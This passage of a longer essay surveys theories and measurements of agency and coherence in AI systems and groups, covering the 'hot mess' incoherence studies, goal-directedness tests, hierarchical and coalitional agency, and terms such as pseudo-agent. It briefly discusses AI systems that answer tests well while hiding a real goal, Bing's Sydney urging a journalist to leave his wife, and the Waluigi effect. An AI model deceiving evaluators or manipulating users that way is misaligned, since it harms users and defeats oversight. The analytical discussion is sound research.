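A simpler approach is to ask people. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that more intelligent systems would become more like utility maximisers. He argued that pursuing a single well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. To test this, he had one group of people rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group rank them by coherence.

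The more intelligent the first group considered something, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it, and this held within each category. He concluded, in a passage quoted in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that creating human-level AI is not likely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal.

The survey is weak evidence for this. Anthropic describes the judges as experts, but Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* says that Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends. Separate groups made the two rankings, so no judge could make them match, but the groups could still have shared assumptions. People also know much more about the contradictions in human lives than in the lives of ants.

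It is also unclear what the judges were ranking. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one reader agrees that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. Another replies that the survey's three questions about coherence mixed at least two ideas. Jakub thinks what matters is how much a system influences its surroundings, because an incoherent system with enough influence could still do great harm.

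### Repeated errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a kind of incoherence directly. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose Pip should order 20 sacks of flour. If it always orders 25, the average squared error is 25, all of it from bias. If it orders 15 half the time and 25 the other half, the error is again 25, all of it from variance. The researchers defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

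They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Because harder questions usually take longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were still more incoherent in the longer attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

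Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their errors also became less incoherent, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the results were noisy. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That is a lot to infer from the share of error that comes from variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model whose errors are all tiny can count as almost completely incoherent, while a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, counts as perfectly coherent. The post also criticises the researchers for largely assuming away deceptive AI systems, which could answer test questions well and reveal their real goal only later.

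The measure works best when applied to results. For the programming tasks, the researchers recorded which checks the finished code passed, so a model could use different methods without seeming incoherent. For open-ended questions about safety, they measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time. That variation makes its answers hard to predict, but doesn't show whether it would act on any of them. All the models tested date from 2025, and later ones can complete much longer tasks.

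### Is the model doing its best?

A model may also fail because it lacks the skill, which tells us nothing about its goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this complication by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved using all its abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

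Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would produce a tower of 15 centimetres, and full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 18. If the model builds one of 17, its score is two thirds. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its abilities allow.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. In a separate task, each model estimated the height of a single block. The researchers combined the errors from this task with the real block heights in 10,000 simulations to calculate how tall the towers would have been if the model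 had measured as carefully as it could. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers despite distractions and random mistakes.

Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for two of them. The difference was much smaller than the likely error. The model wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so.

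Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. More skilled models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers as a separate task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the main tasks, which suggests that the tests measured a fairly stable trait, at least in this one simulated world. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not use its full abilities.

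The scores cover only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing another goal. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model didn't try on either, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers could not properly test reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses.

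*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally hard, and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. It did less well when the task became harder or contained irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The researchers then used probes to look for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, before and after it reasoned. If an agent heads for a decoy while a probe can still locate the real target, the agent probably still has the information but uses it badly.

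## Can one theory describe agents made of other agents?

A test for agency can give different results for a company depending on whether the observer also records the directors' choices. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, wants a theory in which the company and its directors are agents at the same time. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he points out that many agents seem to consist of smaller ones. Companies contain departments, states contain citizens, and bodies contain cells that regulate themselves. He calls the larger agent a superagent and the smaller ones its subagents.

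### Kulveit's requirements

Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide what counts as an agent, and he is interested in cases where the stance is useful at two levels or more. He has three requirements for a mathematical theory of such cases:

- Objects at every level are of the same type. A theory in which people vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent and can't join a larger group. A theory that meets this requirement is scale-free.
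- The theory can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels.
- The objects represent intentions, so they need something like beliefs and goals.

Kulveit told Daniel Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries, but that there is no comparable theory of how a whole relates to its parts. His example is a cult. Its members seem to lose some of their agency to the group, but they approve of what they are doing and their utility functions now match the cult's, so comparing utilities alone would not reveal a problem. Kulveit also wants to describe the opposite case, such as a family that makes its members more capable.

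Existing theories partly describe agents made of other agents. The theory of voting describes how members influence a group, but it can't easily represent a company's wish for more loyal employees. In a market, influence runs both ways, since traders set prices and also respond to them. Kulveit thinks buying and selling are still too limited as a model, because real people also advise one another and make private deals, and poorer or less capable traders may lose out.

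Kulveit thinks the gap matters for AI because developers and users give a language model conflicting aims. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft had asked it to be engaging, and the journalist, who presumably wanted a good story, got one. On Kulveit's reading, the chatbot did some of what people wanted from it, but nobody had worked out how it should combine their wishes.

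A reviewer of Kulveit's proposal suggested a test for whether two agents form a third. The reviewer ascribes intent to a choice only if some beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each pick heads, pick tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Each may have a good reason, such as believing that the other can foresee and exploit any definite choice. But no goal of the pair makes two coin flips the single best plan, because an average of the four possible results can't beat the best of them. By this test, each player is an agent, but the pair is not.

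### Adding up utilities

Economics already has an answer to how utility maximisers could form a larger one. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered a group that is itself a utility maximiser, has the same beliefs as its members, and follows their preferences whenever they all agree. He proved that its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n,$$

apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices. The weights $w_i$ are fixed. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, the group must be indifferent between them, so its utility can depend only on the members' utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages everyone's expected utility in the same proportions, and only a weighted sum keeps the group's utility in step with that.

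This satisfies Kulveit's first requirement, since the group is the same kind of object as its members. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks it is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob have to share ten cakes, and each person's utility is the number of cakes they get. The group gives all ten to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every split is equally good, so an outsider could decide which one the group chooses by offering it a tiny reward. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but a utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would want to back out.

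Critics replied that this depends on valuing every cake equally. If the first cake matters more than the tenth, a weighted sum can produce a sensible division. They also argued more generally that capable agents who merge should become a utility maximiser. Such agents should want a policy that can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off. If Alice and Bob can use coin tosses to choose between policies, any such policy will maximise some weighted sum of their expected utilities.

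Ngo accepts much of this for ideal bargainers, but real ones can lie. If the group gives cakes to whoever is cheaper to supply, both members have a reason to misstate their costs. A member who learns that it will get no more cakes also has a reason to leave. Supporters of Harsanyi's answer treat these problems as practical details, whereas Ngo thinks they show that something is missing from the theory. Ngo seems right about any theory that has to describe companies and human minds, since much of what holds a company together exists to deal with dishonesty and broken promises.

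### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fixed weights also depend on the members having the same beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what happens when beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

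| The robot's policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is a bet, and both people prefer it in advance. Critch and Russell prove that a robot which looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't match it for both of them. To get the best policy, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has now seen.

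If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and Bob's becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores $0.45 \times 30 = 13.5$, while splitting it scores $0.5 \times 20 = 10$. If each had been only 60 percent sure, the robot would have split the cake, because a 0.6 chance of a whole cake is worth 18 in expectation and a guaranteed half is worth 20.

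The weights change in the same way as a rational observer's confidence in two rival theories. The robot acts exactly like a single agent that doesn't know whether it lives in the world Alice expects, where only her utility counts, or in the world Bob expects, where only his does. It is still a kind of utility maximiser, but its beliefs can't be separated from its goals, because evidence about the cake also changes whom it serves. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

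This makes the changing tastes of a market look more reasonable. Traders who predict well become richer, so their preferences count for more, much as in Critch and Russell's theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had suggested side bets to rescue contracts between people who disagree, and in the theorem an efficient contract already contains those bets. But some shifts of wealth in a market reward luck, as when Alice or Bob got a windfall by happening to hear first about an outsider offering 30,000 peppers.

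The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, no longer change their own in response, and keep to the policy after the bet is settled. Critch and Russell would like later work to drop some of these assumptions and cover people who keep some control over the robot. The result shows what an agreement should look like, but not how to reach it or make it last.

### Coalitions in place of sums

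Ngo's alternative is coalitional agency, the idea that an agent is a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that contain subagents of their own. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, he treated a person's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves. For example, a medieval believer who wants above all to get to heaven may later conclude that souls don't exist. To keep the goal unchanged, the believer would have to plan around elaborate hypothetical worlds in which heaven is real, so it makes more sense to adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while alive. Ngo describes the change as a bargain between the old goal and a general drive to make the person's goals fit together.

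On this view, a simple subagent that secures influence early can keep it long after cleverer ones appear. Ngo says that his own childhood goals still affect what he does. He admits that ascribing so much awareness to parts of an AI system is speculative, and that training may change a system's goals without giving the parts any chance to bargain. He also cannot fully explain what would make the parts keep their agreements. He tentatively suggests that an agent which breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now.

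In 2025 he proposed a more definite structure. Members who can't trust one another to be honest should agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each does best by following honestly. For example, when two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose. The first child does best by cutting it evenly, and nobody has to ask how much either child likes cake. Members could also take charge of different kinds of decision, vote, or choose one member to delegate to others.

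Ngo thinks members should bargain over procedures because they can't foresee every decision they will face. For example, a rule about who decides what to eat covers dishes that nobody had thought of, while a contract about pizza doesn't.

This solution creates a problem with Kulveit's first requirement. A rule such as "one cuts, the other chooses" has no beliefs or goals, so the members are agents but the group is only a procedure. Ngo hopes to avoid this by using market prices as the group's beliefs, auctions to choose its actions and votes to settle its values. He conjectures that ideal utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this.

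### A market that holds beliefs

Averaging subagents' forecasts gives them a reason to misreport. If one subagent thinks rain is 60 percent likely and expects another to say 80, it can bring a simple average to 60 by saying 40. In a prediction market, subagents instead buy and sell claims that pay a dollar if an event happens. A subagent that thinks a claim is too cheap can make money by buying it, which also moves the price towards its own estimate.

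The theory of logical induction works out one example of such a market in full. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in 2016. It explains how to form reasonable beliefs about mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Filan describes it as a market in which simple subagents bet against one another. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price is the market's degree of belief.

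Suppose the market prices a share in "this number is prime" at 40 cents and a share in "this number is a perfect square" at 30 cents. No number is both. If a share in "this number is prime or a perfect square" costs 80 cents, a trader can sell that share, buy the other two for 70 cents and keep 10 cents whatever the number is. If the market kept mispricing shares this way, the trader's profits could grow without limit.

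Under the central criterion of logical induction, no trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably quickly may have possible winnings that grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. This is less strict than requiring the market to be inexploitable, because the market can still lose a little to many traders, and a market that has to learn can hardly avoid some losses.

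Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Their method includes every trader of the permitted kind, limits each one's losses, and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing, whichever unproved statements turn out to be true. In the long run the prices obey the laws of probability. If nobody can quickly predict some far-off digits of pi, the price of each possible digit settles at about ten cents. The method needs far too much computing time to be practical, but it shows that many narrow traders can together produce a coherent set of beliefs that none of them holds.

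The market has only those beliefs. It can price the claim that a certain program will eventually stop running, but it has no preference about whether the program stops. A logical inductor therefore supplies at most an agent's beliefs, and not its preferences.

Ngo takes Critch and Russell's theorem as a sign that bargaining leads towards prediction markets, since both give more influence to those who forecast accurately. The theorem supports the link between accuracy and influence, but it assumes that everyone already knows what the others believe, which is much of what a market is supposed to reveal.

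### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston, combines beliefs and goals more closely. It builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Higher levels of the brain send predictions down, and lower levels send back the errors. In active inference, a person can reduce an error by changing either the prediction or the world. Someone who strongly predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by picking up the cup.

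Some predictions need to be hard to revise, or the brain would change them to match whatever happened. Kulveit told Filan that evolution fixes a few of them, such as the expectation of a normal body temperature. A person who gets too cold can't learn to expect a low body temperature, so they act to warm up. Over time they also learn to expect to be wearing a jacket in cold weather, and this expectation works like a goal. Without any fixed predictions, the brain would mostly act to make its surroundings easier to predict.

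Filan doubted that one mechanism could handle both beliefs and desires, because they differ in what Demski called directionality. He thought an error about a cup should travel to the brain when someone is looking at the cup, but to the hand when they want to pick it up. Kulveit answered that the brain can start from the prediction that the hand will soon be holding the cup and infer the most likely muscle positions, much as it fills in details when predicting what it will see.

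Kulveit says that neuroscientists broadly accept the account of perception, but that the claim about action is more controversial. He compares the mathematics to quantum physics in the 1920s, when nobody was sure which formulations were equivalent. The theory attracts him because it describes everything as roughly the same type of object, a belief, and lets influence run both up and down.

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent* (2024) models computers, organisms, armies and economies as stacks of layers, and gives a proof that how well the upper layers adapt depends on how well the lower ones do. On this account, present-day AI resembles an inflexible bureaucracy because its lower layers stay fixed while people use it, whereas living things adapt at their lower layers too.

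Ngo likes that active inference unites beliefs and goals. It can include utility maximisation as a special case, if the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's goals. But he objects that the theory treats the parts of an agent as cooperative and allows strategic behaviour only between agents. A wish to finish a report and a wish to sleep can obstruct each other much as two people can, and a scale-free theory has to describe both conflicts with the same tools.

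### Choosing actions and values

Markets are a poor way for subagents to choose actions, because a trader can profit from predicting one part of a plan, but the plan succeeds only if all its parts fit together. For example, if one subagent wants to pass a lamp post on the left and another on the right, a compromise between them would steer the agent into the post.

Ngo therefore proposes auctions. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner collects whatever reward follows. This discourages exaggeration, because a subagent that expects a reward of 10 has no reason to bid 12. Filan mentions an existing model of this kind by Caspar Oesterheld and others, in which every subagent regularly receives some money. Even one that has lost a million times can eventually afford another bid, which partly answers Kulveit's worry about weak participants in markets.

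No event can settle a bet about which values are right, so Ngo turns to voting for questions of value. He favours a system that Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for moral decisions, in which the group draws one ballot at random and adopts that voter's favourite option. The group can then judge a plan by how closely its likely results match the whole pattern of votes. Because a single ballot decides, the group can't combine several majorities into a contradiction, as the three directors did over their factory.

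The system also encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents have one vote each, and each values its own favourite at 10, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 7. Each expects 5 if both vote for their favourites, and gets 7 if both vote for the compromise. But if only one breaks the agreement, it expects $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 7 = 8.5$. The compromise therefore needs enforcement, the problem Ngo hoped incentive-compatible procedures would remove. He also notes that subagents have a reason to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

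### Would a coalition last?

One critic thinks coalitions are unstable because the members could pick a leader at random and let it decide everything, which would make the coalition an ordinary utility maximiser. The critic's example is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, some of which sting while others digest food. The organisms work together so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour without thinking of it as a coalition. On this view, natural selection and training turn good subagents into components.

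Ngo replies that choosing a leader at random is bad for everyone. Critch and Russell's cake example supports him, since tossing a coin for the whole cake gives Alice and Bob only 15 each, while splitting it gives them 20. He adds that countries often fall into dictatorship, but those that do tend to fall behind those that don't. The cake example addresses only part of the objection, because a group that maximises the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities also splits the cake, and that group is a single utility maximiser without being a dictatorship. Coalitional agency needs a reason why members wouldn't merge in this way, and Ngo's best one is that they can't trust one another or foresee every decision.

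The same critic objects that some agents have no subagents. A simple chess program searches through moves and scores the resulting positions, and none of its parts bargain. Ngo accepts that the division into subagents has to end somewhere. He expects it to end with simple agents that have very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, and he doesn't mind calling these utility maximisers. He also expects perfect coalitions and perfect utility maximisers to behave alike, but his theory is about agents that can't plan for everything. Such agents benefit when one part can reject another's clever plan from experience alone.

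Another objection is that a theory which works at every scale may leave out what matters most at a particular one. Selection can explain some cooperation. Ants in a colony survive or die together, so they mostly cooperate, and a company can plan ten years ahead if nothing is likely to bankrupt it sooner. But selection doesn't explain how millions of strangers build a country that sends people to the Moon. The critic argues that a theory has to explain how intelligent creatures extend their values to people they will never meet. This seems right, though it may not count against having a scale-free theory, since game theory is useful even though it doesn't explain why people want what they want.

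The lack of mathematics is a more immediate problem. Ngo called many of his ideas half-formed, and nobody has proved that bargaining leads to his combination of markets, auctions and votes. Without a proof, the theory makes few testable predictions.

### Agents as probability distributions

Some mathematics has followed. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which stands for both what it expects and what it favours. An agent's utility for outcome $o$ is $\ln P_i(o)$. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to give the text they see the highest possible log probability. A group combines its members by

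$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1 and $Z$ makes the probabilities do the same. Taking logarithms turns the product into Harsanyi's weighted sum. The group doesn't always pick the highest-scoring outcome, though, so a slightly larger weight no longer wins everything.

A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose Maya and Leo spend their evenings together and have equal weights:

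| | Walk | Film | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Leo | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Together | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Maya's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, and so does Leo's, because each blocks the other's second choice and they more often take the walk they both like best. Lee and colleagues prove that both members can't gain when there are only two possible outcomes. For example, if Maya wanted a walk 80 percent of the time and Leo 60 percent, the group would walk about 71 percent of the time, and Maya would lose. They also prove simply averaging the members' probabilities never benefits one member without harming another. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, so this result supports Ngo's reply about random leaders.

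Lee and colleagues prove that a group can benefit a member without benefiting the member's own parts. Suppose Maya consists of two equal parts. One wants a film 63 percent of the time, a walk 33 percent and a concert 3 percent. The other wants a walk 97 percent of the time and a film nearly all the rest. Together they produce Maya's original preferences. When she joins Leo, Maya is better off but both her parts are worse off, the first because there are fewer films and the second because even 90 percent is too few walks. This comes close to what Kulveit wanted to describe in a cult. Lee and colleagues also show that some sets of agents can't form a group that benefits them all, whatever the weights.

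The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement neatly, since people, parts of people and groups are all probability distributions. It does less well on the others. Its measure of benefit is odd, because a member can gain only if the group is less random than the member was alone. By that measure, Maya would do better still by taking a walk every evening, which she could decide to do without Leo. The members also never bargain, lie or break promises, so the theory omits the conflicts that led Ngo to reject Harsanyi's answer.

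Lee and colleagues prove that any agent of the kind they study can be divided into as many different subagents as one likes. A successful division is therefore weak evidence about which subagents a system really has, as it was with Wentworth's committees of vetoes.

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after a villain in Nintendo's Mario games. Some users of language models report that training a model to be helpful makes it easier to bring out a hostile character. In the theory, a model is a combination of characters. If training gives a kind character more weight but keeps the model's overall behaviour almost the same, either similar characters must lose weight or an opposed character must gain weight to offset the change. They also prove that, for the same small overall change in the model, bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces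 harmful outcomes more than strengthening the kind one alone.

Both results hold only for small changes. Lee and colleagues present them as a baseline for reasoning and don't claim to have found characters like these as separate parts of any real model.

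## What should these systems be called?

Lee and colleagues define an agent as a probability distribution. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, and in the software industry an "AI agent" is usually a language model with tools. Researchers have coined more exact terms for systems that pursue goals imperfectly, but for different purposes, so the terms cover different systems.

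### As-if agents and optimising systems

Economists often treat people and companies as maximisers without claiming to know what goes on inside them. The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* explains that modern microeconomics assumes each person or company optimises its own measure of satisfaction, which makes behaviour predictable enough to model. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended this kind of assumption with the example of an expert billiards player. A physicist can predict the shots by assuming that the player solves complicated equations before each one, even though the player does not. Friedman also said that the leaves on a tree grow as if each were trying to catch as much sunlight as its neighbours allow.

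An as-if agent is anything whose behaviour a model of a maximiser predicts well. Gary Becker's random shoppers together count as one, because on average they buy what a utility maximiser would. This definition is good enough for an economist who wants to forecast sales, but it is less useful for predicting what a system will do in new conditions, where a real maximiser and something that only happens to act like one may behave differently.

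*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, defines an optimising system without reference to beliefs or desires. It is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes and will do so again after a push. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one.

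One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still reaches about 1.414, but if they overwrite it with −5, it settles on about −1.414, whose square is also two. The basin of guesses that lead to 1.414 therefore has an edge, as Flint thinks all basins do.

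Flint studies a system together with whatever it acts on. For example, a team of builders and their bricks form one optimising system, which rebuilds a wall if someone removes it overnight. He compares asking which part of a system does the optimising to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. On this view, there may be no answer to whether Pip's weights or its scaffold is the real agent, but we can still ask whether the whole arrangement keeps the bakery supplied with flour when a delivery fails.

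Flint compares optimising systems in three ways:

- Robustness: how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A tree can grow back even after someone cuts it down at the base.
- Duality: how easily an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. This is easy for a robot that moves a vase, but impossible for a tree.
- Retargetability: whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory can make it put the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different spot.

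Pip is easy to retarget, since one new sentence in its instructions can make it buy rye flour instead of wheat. A board can retarget a company with one vote, though the staff may take months to follow. A government can retarget a market only by changing what thousands of traders want or can earn, for example with a tax. The market still fits Flint's definition loosely, because a system can have many target states. Alice and Bob don't always return to the same prices, but they keep trading until no further trade would help them both.

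### Six terms compared

The table applies the two terms above, and four from earlier discussions, to five systems. A bare language model is one without a scaffold. Many entries are inferences from the definitions, because the people who use the terms didn't discuss every case.

| Term | Used by | Meaning | Thermostat | Market | Firm | Bare language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
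| Pseudo-agent | Grace | Pushes towards particular goals without being a utility maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Partial agent | Demski | Optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others | Unclear | Yes, if no trader is large | Yes | Yes, if it only learned to predict text | Yes |
| Quasi-agent | Chalmers | An observer can interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires | Probably | Probably | Yes | No, but a conversation with it is one | Yes |
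| Group agent | List and Pettit | An organised group that forms and acts on its own judgements and goals | No | No | Usually | No | No |
| As-if agent | Economists | A model of a maximiser predicts its behaviour well | Yes | If wealth shares stay fixed | Partly | If its choices are orderly | Partly |
| Optimising system | Flint | Tends towards a few target states from many starting points, despite disturbances | Yes, with its room | Loosely | Yes, with its surroundings | No | Yes, with their surroundings |

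The thermostat is marked unclear in Demski's row because its heater is its only channel, so it has no other channel to ignore. Flint's row excludes the bare model because he excludes a similar case, a neural network that processes a picture once to identify the faces in it. A model that keeps editing a program until the program works is different, because it can also repair another line that someone breaks halfway through.

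Only the company fits all six terms at least partly, and the bare language model fits them worst.

### Where the words mislead

Grace's term "pseudo-agent" includes every human being, so calling a language model "only a pseudo-agent" doesn't contrast it with a person, even though the name suggests something that only pretends to be an agent. Demski's term "partial agent" describes which channels of influence a system uses, not how close it is to being an agent, as the name might suggest. A partial agent may use its few channels extremely well. The ideal honest forecaster, for example, never steers events, however good its forecasts are. Grace's machine made of reflexes, by contrast, may be weak in every channel it has.

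Chalmers chose "quasi" to be neutral about whether a system really has beliefs. A programmer can discuss whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux or Windows, which affects the code it produces, without first settling whether models can believe anything. But readers easily take "quasi-belief" to mean a belief that isn't real, although by Chalmers's definition people have quasi-beliefs too.

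The term is also very broad. Congdon notes that Chalmers ascribes quasi-beliefs even to a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment. Congdon objects that by this standard ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could quasi-desire to know more about its users, although talking to a modern model feels different in kind. Congdon suggests describing what a model predicts and what it steers towards, which avoids borrowing words for human states of mind.

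How well words like "belief" fit a language model depends on what engineers have added to it. Murray Shanahan argues in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that people should be careful about ascribing beliefs to a simple chatbot, which can't check whether a pot is full of water, but can be less careful if the system can see, or can look things up and run code. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) partly extends this to goals and intentions, and suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might justify talk of desires and selfhood.

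"Optimising system" covers far too much for most purposes, unlike "group agent", which covers too little. *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions count any system that settles into a stable state as optimising, while people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. One critic of Flint adds that bacteria optimise for infection and runaway global warming optimises for heat. Both are dangerous, but the remedies have little in common with AI safety. The critic thinks an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can succeed without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in.

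The word "agent" on its own can also mislead. In law and much of economics, an agent acts for a principal, as an estate agent does when selling someone else's house. Jensen and Meckling's manager with the grand office is an agent of the shareholders in this sense, though not a faithful one. A perfect agent of this kind would do the job exactly as the principal wished. A company is usually the principal in its own dealings, because its employees sign contracts for it. A lawyer can therefore say that a company acts only through its agents without contradicting a philosopher who calls the company itself an agent, because they are using the word in different senses.

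Software companies would call Pip an AI agent, whatever its preferences, because it uses tools and works through several steps by itself. Figures on how many businesses use AI agents are therefore no evidence of how many have bought anything close to a utility maximiser.

### An argument that changes the meaning halfway

Loose terms do the most damage when an argument needs the same one twice. Grace found an example in the standard case for AI catastrophe. In simplified form, it goes like this:

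1. Companies will build goal-directed AI, because customers want to give a machine an objective and let it work out the strategy.
2. A goal-directed AI with slightly wrong goals will try to control everything it can.
3. Therefore, if companies get the goals slightly wrong, they will build AI that tries to control everything it can.

The second premise assumes that the AI is a utility maximiser. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on a world of red cubes. But if both projects might fail for lack of energy, each has a reason to take energy from the other, and a maximiser would act on that reason whenever it expected to gain. Even some maximisers are exceptions. A person who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering money to invest in better chess.

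Customers can get what they want from a much less single-minded system. Grace describes an AI system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans strategy and forecasts the market, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that pattern of behaviour.

So the first premise is plausible if "goal-directed" means "pseudo-agent", and the second is plausible if it means "utility maximiser". The conclusion follows only if the word means the same in both. But if it means "utility maximiser" throughout, it is no longer clear that companies will want to build such systems, and if it means "pseudo-agent", it is no longer clear that the systems will seek control.

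Someone might repair the argument by showing that training or self-modification turns pseudo-agents into maximisers. Jenner and Treutlein's reply instead avoids the ambiguity by defining goal-directedness as reliable success and adding a claim about how capable AI will become. Both repairs need evidence beyond the fact that a system is called "goal-directed".

### A profile in place of a single word

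Another approach is to describe what a system can do without deciding whether it is an agent. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divide agency into four components, using the example of making tea. A person wants a cup of tea (the goal), knows where the kettle is (situational awareness), decides to go downstairs and put it on (planning), and has the hands and legs to do so (the capacity to act).

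These components don't all have to come from the same source. A coach may supply a plan, while the client supplies everything else. A doctor who runs tests and recommends treatment at home supplies the plan and much of the understanding behind it. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goals, which come from the person who died.

| | Market | Company | Pip with its scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
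| Goals | Each trader has their own | The company's stated aims, along with those of its departments and staff | Mostly the bakery's instructions |
| Situational awareness | Traders' knowledge, partly summarised in prices | Accounts and reports, spread across departments | Sales figures, notes and emails in the text, plus what the model learned in training |
| Planning | Only within individual traders and firms | Managers and the board | The model |
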